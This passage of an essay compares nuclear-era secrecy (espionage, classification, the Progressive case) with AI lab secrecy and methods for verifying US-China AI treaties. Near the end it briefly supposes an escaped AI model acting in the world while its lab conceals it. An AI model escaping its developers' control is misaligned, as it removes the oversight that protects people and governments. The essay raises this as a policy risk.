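Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* describes the 1945 material, part of which Fuchs handed to a courier that September.

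Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are surprisingly low. Wellerstein thinks it sped up the work little, if at all. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Holloway takes a position between them in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). He considers the intelligence very significant but believes that Soviet physicists, who had done strong work on chain reactions before the war, could have carried on more slowly without it.

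Soviet secrecy and suspicion wasted some of what the spies collected. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected the early reports were a trap because they were too good. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, could not tell his colleagues about the espionage. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he suggested promising lines of research in seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves. Even with full American details, they still had to find out how Soviet glues and solders behaved.

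Stolen information can also mislead those who steal it. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* quotes the physicist Hans Bethe's judgement that every important point of the American hydrogen bomb programme was wrong when Fuchs passed on its ideas. Fuchs also passed on the idea of radiation implosion, which later proved essential, but nobody on either side yet understood its importance.

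Secrecy also gave American leaders false confidence. According to *Atomic Secrecy*, the Soviet test of 1949 came years before they expected it, though scientists were less surprised. Fuchs confessed a few months later, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that the revelations influenced a further decision by President Truman on the hydrogen bomb. The theft therefore sped up the race partly because its discovery alarmed the United States.

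### Material mattered more than drawings

Besides a design, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Suppose a country needs K years to work out a design and M years to make the material, and does both at once. It then has a bomb after

max(K, M) years.

If the design takes five years and the material takes four, stealing the design saves one year. It saves no time if the material takes five years or more.

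Holloway's account fits this model fairly well. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. A find of 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany saved Kurchatov a year on his first experimental reactor, by his own reckoning. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. (The model is too simple in one respect, because spies also reported on how to make the material, which reduced M as well as K.)

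An American experiment suggested the same thing. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years, two of them produced a plutonium design that the laboratory's experts thought would probably work, though they had no plutonium to build it with.

Control of material has its own limits. Groves claimed in late 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union found plenty once it searched hard. Some knowledge also helps a country get the material. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from a Dutch contractor to Pakistan, which used the technology to make material for its bombs. His network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. These secrets were worth guarding because getting the material was the step that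 held other countries back.

### Delayed work and lost advisers

Compartmentalization created dangers inside the Manhattan Project. At the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee, most staff didn't know they were making material for a bomb, so they didn't know that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist from Los Alamos, happened to notice the risk. Oppenheimer then sent Richard Feynman to tell the army that the plant couldn't operate safely unless its engineers understood what they were handling. The two separated teams of auditors at Larkfield might miss a similar danger.

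Nobody has measured how much research was delayed or duplicated overall because of secrecy. In 1970 a Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that classifying technical information could "easily do far more harm than good" by stifling criticism and frustrating researchers. This finding, quoted in the Moynihan Commission's *Protecting Secrets and Reducing Secrecy*, carries some weight because the task force was advising the military.

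Security clearance rules could also exclude the people a project needed most. In early 1942 the US Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the leading scientists working on fission, because he had signed petitions it considered radical. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, overruled the Navy. He argued it was safer to have such people inside the project, under oath and observation, than outside it.

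Oppenheimer had no such protector in 1954. He had opposed a rushed programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly because the favoured design might never work and making its ingredients would use reactors that could otherwise produce plutonium, as *Restricted Data* explains. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, disagreed with him about nuclear weapons and convened a hearing on whether he was a security risk, according to *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan 2018). Oppenheimer lost his clearance, and with it his role as an adviser. His doubts about the early design had been sound, though a different design had worked by the time of the hearing.

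Oppenheimer had lied to security officers during the war, so there were real grounds for concern about him. But his security hearing also examined the advice he had given, so every other adviser could see that they might lose their access if they gave unwelcome advice. If an AI lab required clearances to use its best models, whoever granted the clearances would have the same power over internal critics.

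### What the public didn't learn

Officials also used secrecy to hide harm. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium, mostly without informed consent. In an April 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to keep documents on human experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Most of the patients' names and stories became public only in the 1990s.

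Fallout harmed far more people. Nuclear tests in Nevada in the 1950s scattered radioactive iodine over pastures, and children took it in through milk. The commission warned Kodak before tests, because fallout was ruining its film, but didn't warn families about their milk. Half of this iodine decays every eight days, so the share left after t days is

(1/2)^(t/8).

Nuclear tests in Nevada contaminated milk with radioactive iodine-131. A 1997 study by the National Cancer Institute implied that the fallout caused between 11,000 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers. Only about 3% of the iodine remains after 40 days, so farmers could have turned the milk into cheese or powder and stored it while the iodine decayed. Secrecy didn't cause the fallout, but it kept people from taking this cheap precaution. A warning would have told Moscow little, since people could see the flashes from Las Vegas.

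Courts did little to check claims of secrecy. After three civilians died in the 1948 crash of an Air Force bomber, their widows asked for the accident report, and the government replied that it contained military secrets. In United States v. Reynolds (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. The report, which the Air Force released decades later, described poor maintenance and contained hardly anything about the secret equipment on board.

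Most of Congress knew equally little about the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein explains that the project's leaders feared Congress more than Germany in one respect, because Germany probably couldn't have stopped the project even if it had known about it, whereas Congress could have cut its funding. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to do so unless the War Department told him what the money was for. The secretary of war refused, and Engel eventually backed down. By then a few congressional leaders had been told about the project, but most members were voting for about $2 billion of work that they knew nothing about.

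Sometimes an adversary knew more than the American president. Starting in 1946, US Army codebreakers read Soviet cables that exposed the spies at Los Alamos. A Soviet agent in the Army's own codebreaking service had told Moscow about the codebreaking by 1948, but apparently nobody told Truman. After that, the secrecy mainly kept Americans from learning what the Soviet government already knew.

### Three million people with a stamp

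In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan published the first inquiry into government secrecy that Congress had ordered in forty years. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public can't know. About three million people in government and industry could classify information, and in 1995 they did so an estimated 3.6 million times. According to the commission, there was almost no accountability for these decisions. The government also held more than 1.5 billion pages that were over 25 years old and still secret.

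Much of this material did not need protection. Senator John Kerry's committee had reviewed thousands of documents on missing soldiers. He thought that no more than a couple of hundred pages still mattered, and that officials had often classified the rest "to hide negative political information, not secrets" (quoted in the Moynihan Commission's foreword). Protecting classified information cost more than $5.6 billion in 1995. The Los Angeles Review of Books puts the cost today at roughly $20 billion a year.

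The commission objected to over-classification partly on security grounds. When officials classify trivial papers, more people need clearances, and those people stop taking the markings seriously. The commission wanted officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything, and to let secrets expire after ten years unless someone renewed them. Nearly twenty years later, the archivist Tom Blanton told Congress that most of these changes had never happened (Blanton 2016, *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*).

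The commission's main remedy was a law, because presidents had governed most secrecy by executive order. But a law already covered nuclear information, and it was the most sweeping part of the secrecy system. Whether a law restrains secrecy therefore depends on its terms. A statute on AI secrets could copy the commission's expiry dates or the 1946 Act's presumption that everything is secret.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

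In 1979 a small magazine, The Progressive, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote it, had little training in physics. According to Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, he had interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who co-invented the design. Morland had never held a clearance or stolen a document, but under the 1946 rule his own deductions were restricted data.

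The government offered to remove the sensitive parts of the article. The editors refused because they wanted to draw attention to the secrecy, and a federal judge blocked publication. To persuade the judge, officials had to argue that the article was accurate enough to be dangerous, and in doing so they revealed that Morland was on the right track. Other people began to repeat Morland's research. A researcher found a sensitive weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, an amateur investigator, that covered much of the same ground, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional.

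One government lawyer had complained that nobody could know "what was out there", which is the practical difficulty with making public knowledge secret again. The government would have had to find every library that held the information and silence every amateur, while Hansen needed only one newspaper to publish it. The government did delay the article by about six months. That made little difference in 1979, because no country was waiting for Morland's drawings to build a hydrogen bomb. In AI, the leaders are roughly six months ahead of their followers, so a similar delay could be valuable if the information was scarce. It would be useless for a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

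### Do the costs grow?

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argues that secrecy weakens the side that uses it. In *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989), he defines openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepts that openness also helps adversaries, but expects that in a long peacetime rivalry the open society gains more.

His argument begins by distinguishing ordinary errors, which researchers correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, on which powerful people have staked their money or reputation. An outsider can attack a cherished error in a journal if the science is open, but a critic in a secret project has to persuade the people who would be embarrassed. The outcome then depends on who has more influence. Officials also discover that secrecy hides waste and helps careers, and the habit of secrecy spreads from person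 to person.

Kantrowitz thinks the damage from secrecy takes time to develop. A new organisation that recruits people from open science can keep the habits they bring for a while, which is how he explains the success of secret projects in the Second World War. He therefore considers secrecy useful in a short emergency but damaging as a permanent policy.

A simple calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose secrecy brings a benefit of b a year, while its cost starts at zero and rises by g every year. After t years the total gain is

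bt − gt²/2.

If secrecy's yearly benefit is b = 10 and its yearly cost grows by g = 2 each year, the benefit exceeds the cost each year until year five, and by year ten the total cost has offset the total benefit. If the cost instead stays at 2 a year, secrecy is worthwhile indefinitely.

Some readers who debated the essay on an online forum found this gradual decay plausible, and worried that early successes would keep a secret organisation in favour long after it had stopped working well. Others pointed to the NSA and defence contractors, which had worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse between the 1950s and the 1980s. The NSA probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Companies also routinely develop products in secret and do well.

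The sceptics have the stronger case on the evidence, since Kantrowitz offers few examples and no measurements. He also admits that researchers like him are biased towards openness. But secretive companies are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because they still have to sell the results of their research, and customers notice when a product doesn't work. A lab that keeps its best model for internal use doesn't get that check from customers.

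On this argument, people with short AI timelines can accept more secrecy than people with long ones, because secrecy weakens institutions slowly. The damage hardly matters if the decisive period lasts two years, but over twenty years it could matter more than any single theft. Kantrowitz's proposal suits both groups. He wanted governments to fund small, open research programmes alongside the secret ones, without access to their secrets, so that outsiders could test whether the insiders had missed something.

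### How far the comparison with AI holds

The American government paid for the bomb, owned the plants and could decide to publish the Smyth Report, whereas frontier AI labs are privately owned and their executives decide what to withhold. Government officials must keep their classified papers, which historians eventually read, but a company can delete its records once no law requires it to keep them. However, an AI researcher with doubts can move to a competing lab, while nuclear weapons scientists had far fewer places to go.

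AI secrets lose their value much sooner than nuclear secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the Americans, whereas rival AI developers are only months behind. A ten-year classification period, which the Moynihan Commission would have considered short, would be far too long for most training methods. But each month matters more in AI. If espionage saved the Soviet project two years, the same saving in AI would multiply a model's time horizon by about 100, assuming it doubles every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026.

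The most important difference is that model weights are a file, while a bomb requires a scarce material. A thief with a stolen bomb design still has to get plutonium, which is the hardest part of the work. Stolen weights are ready to run, so they are more like the plutonium than the design, except that the owner still has the original. The low estimates of what atomic spies achieved are therefore no reason to think that stealing weights would achieve little. A thief with weights does need computer chips, AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, but far fewer than a developer needs.

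**Daily civilian use.** Nuclear secrecy loosened when governments wanted nuclear power. For a 1955 conference in Geneva on peaceful uses, the Atomic Energy Commission released studies that helped fill sixteen volumes. AI had a civilian market from the start. Students and accountants use it every day, and thousands of people outside the labs do research on it. A "born secret" rule for AI would make it illegal for students to discuss their own discoveries, and would be even harder to enforce than the nuclear rule that failed to stop Morland's article. Customers soon learn what a released model can do, so secrecy about capabilities works mainly for unreleased models.

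### Weights, insights and facts in the nuclear record

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes between openness about code, science, safety techniques and capabilities. The history of nuclear secrecy also supports treating these separately.

The history of nuclear secrecy supports strong protection for model weights. The nuclear counterpart to weights is plutonium, and hardly any of the harm described above came from guarding it. Physical security at storage sites didn't end Oppenheimer's career or keep families from learning about fallout.

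The nuclear record gives mixed support for keeping insights secret. Compartmentalization caused danger and delay without stopping the spies, though their information may have saved Moscow no more than a couple of years. But Khan's centrifuges show that an insight can be extremely valuable when it removes the main obstacle. For AI developers short of chips, such an insight would be a method that trains a much better model with the same computing power. A lab could strictly guard a few insights of that kind but not ordinary know-how, which would spare most of its researchers the worst restrictions.

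The nuclear record gives the least support to secrecy about what exists and what it does. In 1947 David Lilienthal, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wouldn't write down the number of American bombs even in a document for the president, so he recited the embarrassingly small number from memory. The Soviet government had held American production figures since 1945 and could make its own estimate, while American voters had no basis for one.

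Openness about capabilities can still speed up a race. Stalin's project remained fairly small until the bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, after which he made it a crash programme. American hydrogen bomb tests later added to the urgency. A lab that announces a dramatic new capability may have a similar effect on a government that had not been paying attention, but it will have much less effect on one whose spies had already reported the capability or whose own developers are a few months from matching it.

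## Does lab secrecy help or hinder the verification of international agreements?

Two governments alarmed by each other's AI could agree on limits instead of racing. Each would then have to verify that the other was complying, which could expose the inspected country's secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict between verification and secrecy is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. For example, an inspection thorough enough to prove that a base holds no banned missiles may also show the inspectors how to attack the base.

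### When a deal exists

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and the other watches. In each round the first state can secretly spend k on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. The second state notices an attempt with probability τ, which rises with the access it has. Let S be what the deal is worth to both states together, compared with what follows if it collapses, and let G be what the first state would gain from new weapons. Leaving out the model's discount for later rounds, a deal can keep the first state honest if

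[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the most the deal can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. With S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and a 10% chance of success per round, a state's rival must detect at least a third of its attempts to cheat. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the rival must detect at least 87.5%. The rival therefore has to watch more closely when the state can cheat faster.

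That inequality sets a lower limit on access. There is also an upper limit, because the watcher must not learn so much that it would rather attack or out-arm the other state than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of access satisfies both limits. Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough access that neither state has to admit inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit air forces because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspections would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles after replacing a plan for "anytime anywhere" inspections with a much narrower one.

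Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. He had reason to, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Evidence from three settings can't rule out other explanations, even if those settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, which can lead rivals to make agreements they would otherwise have avoided. Still, the two limits are useful for thinking about how security at AI labs would affect a treaty.

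### Spies, thieves and inspectors

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. That cap lies between Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.

Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing plutonium or enriched uranium is easier to verify than a ban on turning them into weapons, because production is slow and needs a few large plants. A big training run resembles that production because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Post-training and research into better methods are more like the weapons work, since both can happen quickly and almost anywhere. A cap on training is therefore easier to verify than a cap on what models can do, but it misses more, such as the post-training behind GLM-5.3. AI also shares the problem of the interwar aircraft factories, because the chips that serve customers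 can also train a banned model.

Security at the labs makes such a deal harder by keeping out spies. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. A 40% chance of Chinese intelligence noticing a banned run at Larkfield would satisfy the first numerical example above. If Larkfield's new defences cut that chance to 10%, the same deal fails unless Larkfield admits inspectors. The lab can harden its servers next year on its own, but inspections need a treaty, so there could be a long period when neither spies nor inspectors can see inside.

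Keeping capabilities secret also makes verification harder. If Larkfield publishes its models' scores, foreign experts can assess whether the computing it declared could plausibly have produced them. They can't do this for a model they don't know exists. A lab that turns inspectors away for genuine security reasons may also look guilty, as Saddam Hussein did.

On the other side, a cap on training does little if thieves can take a permitted model and develop it further elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³. A thief with stolen weights would need to do only the post-training, which is the smaller task, and a government that hasn't signed the treaty could do it openly.

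Strong weight security also lets a lab give inspectors more access. If Larkfield's weights are readable only inside its chips and every result needs approval before it leaves, an inspector in the building can't take much away. If its servers were poorly secured, any visitor could be in a position to steal the weights. Weight security therefore helps verification more than it hurts once inspectors are allowed in, and does most of its harm in the years before that. Keeping capabilities secret has no comparable benefit for verification.

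A treaty might also require each side to guard its model weights, to keep the treaty's caps effective. Compliance would be awkward to check, because a detailed inspection of a lab's defences would expose their weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mostly leaves labs' general cybersecurity out of its scope, but suggests that whistleblowers could reveal whether staff follow everyday security rules.

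### Finding the chips

Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty start with hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a system in which every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier. States would report each chip's location to an international organisation and keep it in a declared data centre, factory or storage site. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors and seven included a register of chip locations.

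New chips are fairly easy to track. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and three companies make the necessary memory. Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. The smuggling network that Gomes describes moved about 5,000 chips, assuming a price of roughly $30,000 each.

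Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this could start immediately, and also describes a more advanced method for verifying a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not one building from another. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips.

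Undeclared data centres are the weak point in verification. The table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten say is visible from outside such a site, and how long the site would need to exceed each cap, assuming one Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | What an observer sees | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
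| 10,000 | A cooling plant far too large for the building | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |

In a test, a program that searches satellite pictures for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 of these chips, and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single program using public images, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that actively hides a site could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

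So a cap of 10²⁵ is roughly at the limit of what satellites can verify, and the draft treaty's caps are well beyond it. Verification also gets harder as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a cap has to fall tenfold in about 27 months to keep blocking that ability. Eventually the cap would be so low that verification would depend mainly on people who knew about a hidden site and were willing to report it.

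### One training run, checked

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what chips have been used for, which their location doesn't reveal. Suppose Larkfield declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the cap, using 10,000 chips for 23 days. Inspectors would want to know whether that is true, and whether anyone in the country has done a larger training run without declaring it.

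1. Every registered chip regularly stores a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if any weight changes, and nobody can work out the weights from it.
2. Inspectors choose 150 of the country's 500,000 registered chips at random and read their fingerprints. If 10,000 of the chips took part in a secret run, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 10,000/500,000)¹⁵⁰, or about 95%.
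3. The owner of each chip has to account for its fingerprints. Larkfield loads its training code, its data and 1,000 saved copies of the developing model onto a small, sealed group of computers that both governments trust.
4. Those computers pick 20 of the stretches between one saved copy and the next, and repeat the training. If Larkfield invented 15% of the record, they have a 96% chance of hitting an invented stretch. The work costs 2% of the original run.
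5. The computers add up the operations and release a single answer, which is whether the model stayed under the cap.

The inspectors never see the weights or the data. They need to examine only a tiny fraction of the chips, which helps with both limits in Coe and Vaynman's model.

Each step can fail, though. Someone who can alter the chip's built-in software can store false fingerprints. Two honest runs of the same training rarely match exactly, because chips add numbers in varying order and round them differently, so the comparison must allow some differences, which may let cheating go undetected. Larkfield could also construct strange data that makes a false record pass. Baker and colleagues list tests for such data among unsolved research problems.

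To avoid relying on any single method, they describe six layers of verification. The first uses security features inside the chips. Two more use equipment attached from outside, one to intercept the data passing between chips and one to measure things like power use, which shows whether a cluster did more work than its owner declared. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. A full version of each layer should be able to catch a violation by itself. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 survey by Harack and colleagues, covers much of the same material, though Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists it as proposing cryptographic proofs of training but not the repetition of declared work.

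More layers of verification don't help if they all check for the same kind of cheating. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a state that wants to cheat will build the hidden data centre, and inspectors will have a 30% chance of catching it.

Much of the equipment for verifying agreements does not exist yet. Some AI chips already have features that seal data while they compute on it, and researchers have tested ways of checking training records on small language models. But in 2025, Baker and colleagues' list of open problems still included devices to intercept data between chips, tamper-proof server cases, and small clusters that rival states could both trust. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten described the proposals for tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones as unfinished. Whistleblower programmes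 and interviews need little new technology, so they could come first, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes informers.

### Red light, green light

Arms inspectors have worked on similar problems for decades, and found two partial solutions.

**Managed access** lets a host country hide things during an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may cover equipment, switch off computers and let inspectors enter only rooms they pick at random, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance some other way. Britain rehearsed such inspections at its own military sites before the treaty. No member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years, so there is little evidence that managed access works when one country really suspects another. The International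 Atomic Energy Agency has a similar rule for its wider nuclear inspections, which have taken place.

For data centres, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) instead favours a small number of highly structured visits to count specific hardware, as American and Russian inspectors once counted the warheads on each other's missiles. Counting chips would reveal little about the models running on them, though an inspector would still learn how much computing power the lab has.

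An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and displays only yes or no. A nuclear warhead gives off radiation that would reveal its design to anyone who recorded it in detail, so the inspector's detector and computer are sealed in a box that shows a green light if the object contains enough weapons-grade plutonium and a red light if it doesn't. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to Russian visitors on a real weapon component. Britain and Norway later built a simpler one together and practised using it, with Norway playing the nuclear power and a harmless radioactive source standing in for the warhead.

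The trials showed that the boxes could answer correctly without displaying secrets. Getting both sides to trust the same box was harder. The host worries about a hidden recorder, and the inspector about a hidden switch that turns the light green. One remedy is to build several copies from a shared design and choose at random which to use. If the host has rigged one box out of ten, and the inspector uses one and takes the other nine apart, the inspector has a 90% chance of finding the rigged box, provided they can recognise it.

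No treaty has yet used an information barrier on warheads, but Coe and Vaynman describe a similar method that helped make the 1987 missile treaty possible. A sensor at a Soviet factory showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

Step 5 of the check on Larkfield would work like such a box. But an AI chip is far more complicated than a radiation detector, and someone who took one apart to look for a hidden switch might not find it. This is a reason to rely on small, purpose-built devices outside the chip. States would also have to trust the inspectors. A neutral agency could see everything and report only whether a state had complied, but the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives every government a reason to doubt the agency's neutrality.

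### What Washington and Beijing have written down

The United States and China are far from an agreement that would need verification. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments published short texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The texts differ mainly in vocabulary. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage limits anything or provides for inspection. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

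The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it, shortly after the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

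Earlier talks between the United States and China produced few lasting results. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed later that year that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president.

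Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding would also be close to impossible to verify. To check that a person approves each strike, an inspector would need to see the software and procedures of an army preparing for war, which is about the most dangerous access a state could grant. The incident channel is much more practical because it needs no inspectors, but a government can only report incidents it knows about. If Larkfield hides an escaped model from Washington, Washington can't warn Beijing, and Beijing may mistake the model's actions for an American attack.

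### Leaving room for inspectors

Labs are designing their high-security sites now, years before any treaty, and some choices will be expensive to reverse. The draft treaty would require a site to switch off its chips if inspectors can't adequately check them. A lab that had sealed its data centre without planning for inspection might have to rebuild it or leave it idle.

| Security measure | How it could block inspection later | A version that leaves room |
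| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolating the servers | Nobody can attach measuring equipment | Space for power meters and data taps that both sides have examined |
| Destroying old training records | Nothing is left to check | Encrypted records on the isolated servers |
| Compartments | Nobody can confirm the total computing used | A few people who can account for every chip and run, without knowing the methods |
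| Sharing a site with military work | Each visit threatens unrelated secrets | Separate buildings, networks and power supplies |
| Hiding the site | Discovery looks like proof of cheating | A declared location and power capacity |
| Forbidding staff to talk to outsiders | Witnesses stay silent | A protected channel to an agreed body |

Keeping military work elsewhere probably matters most, because it removes the secrets that a government would defend hardest. Inspections in Iraq were so dangerous for Saddam because the weapons sites overlapped with his personal security.

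Keeping training records for inspectors conflicts with security. Storage is cheap, since a thousand saved copies of a 2-terabyte model would fit on about a hundred large hard drives. But the later copies are nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, so they need the same protection as its weights. A lab that finds this too risky could keep fewer copies, but an inspector would then have to repeat longer stretches of training.

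Labs could immediately start publishing a dated cryptographic fingerprint of the complete record of each training run, without a treaty or anyone's permission. A rival could learn nothing about the model or the methods from the fingerprint. If inspectors came to Larkfield three years after a run, the lab could show them the record, and they could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it since publication. They would still have to look for runs that Larkfield had never recorded.
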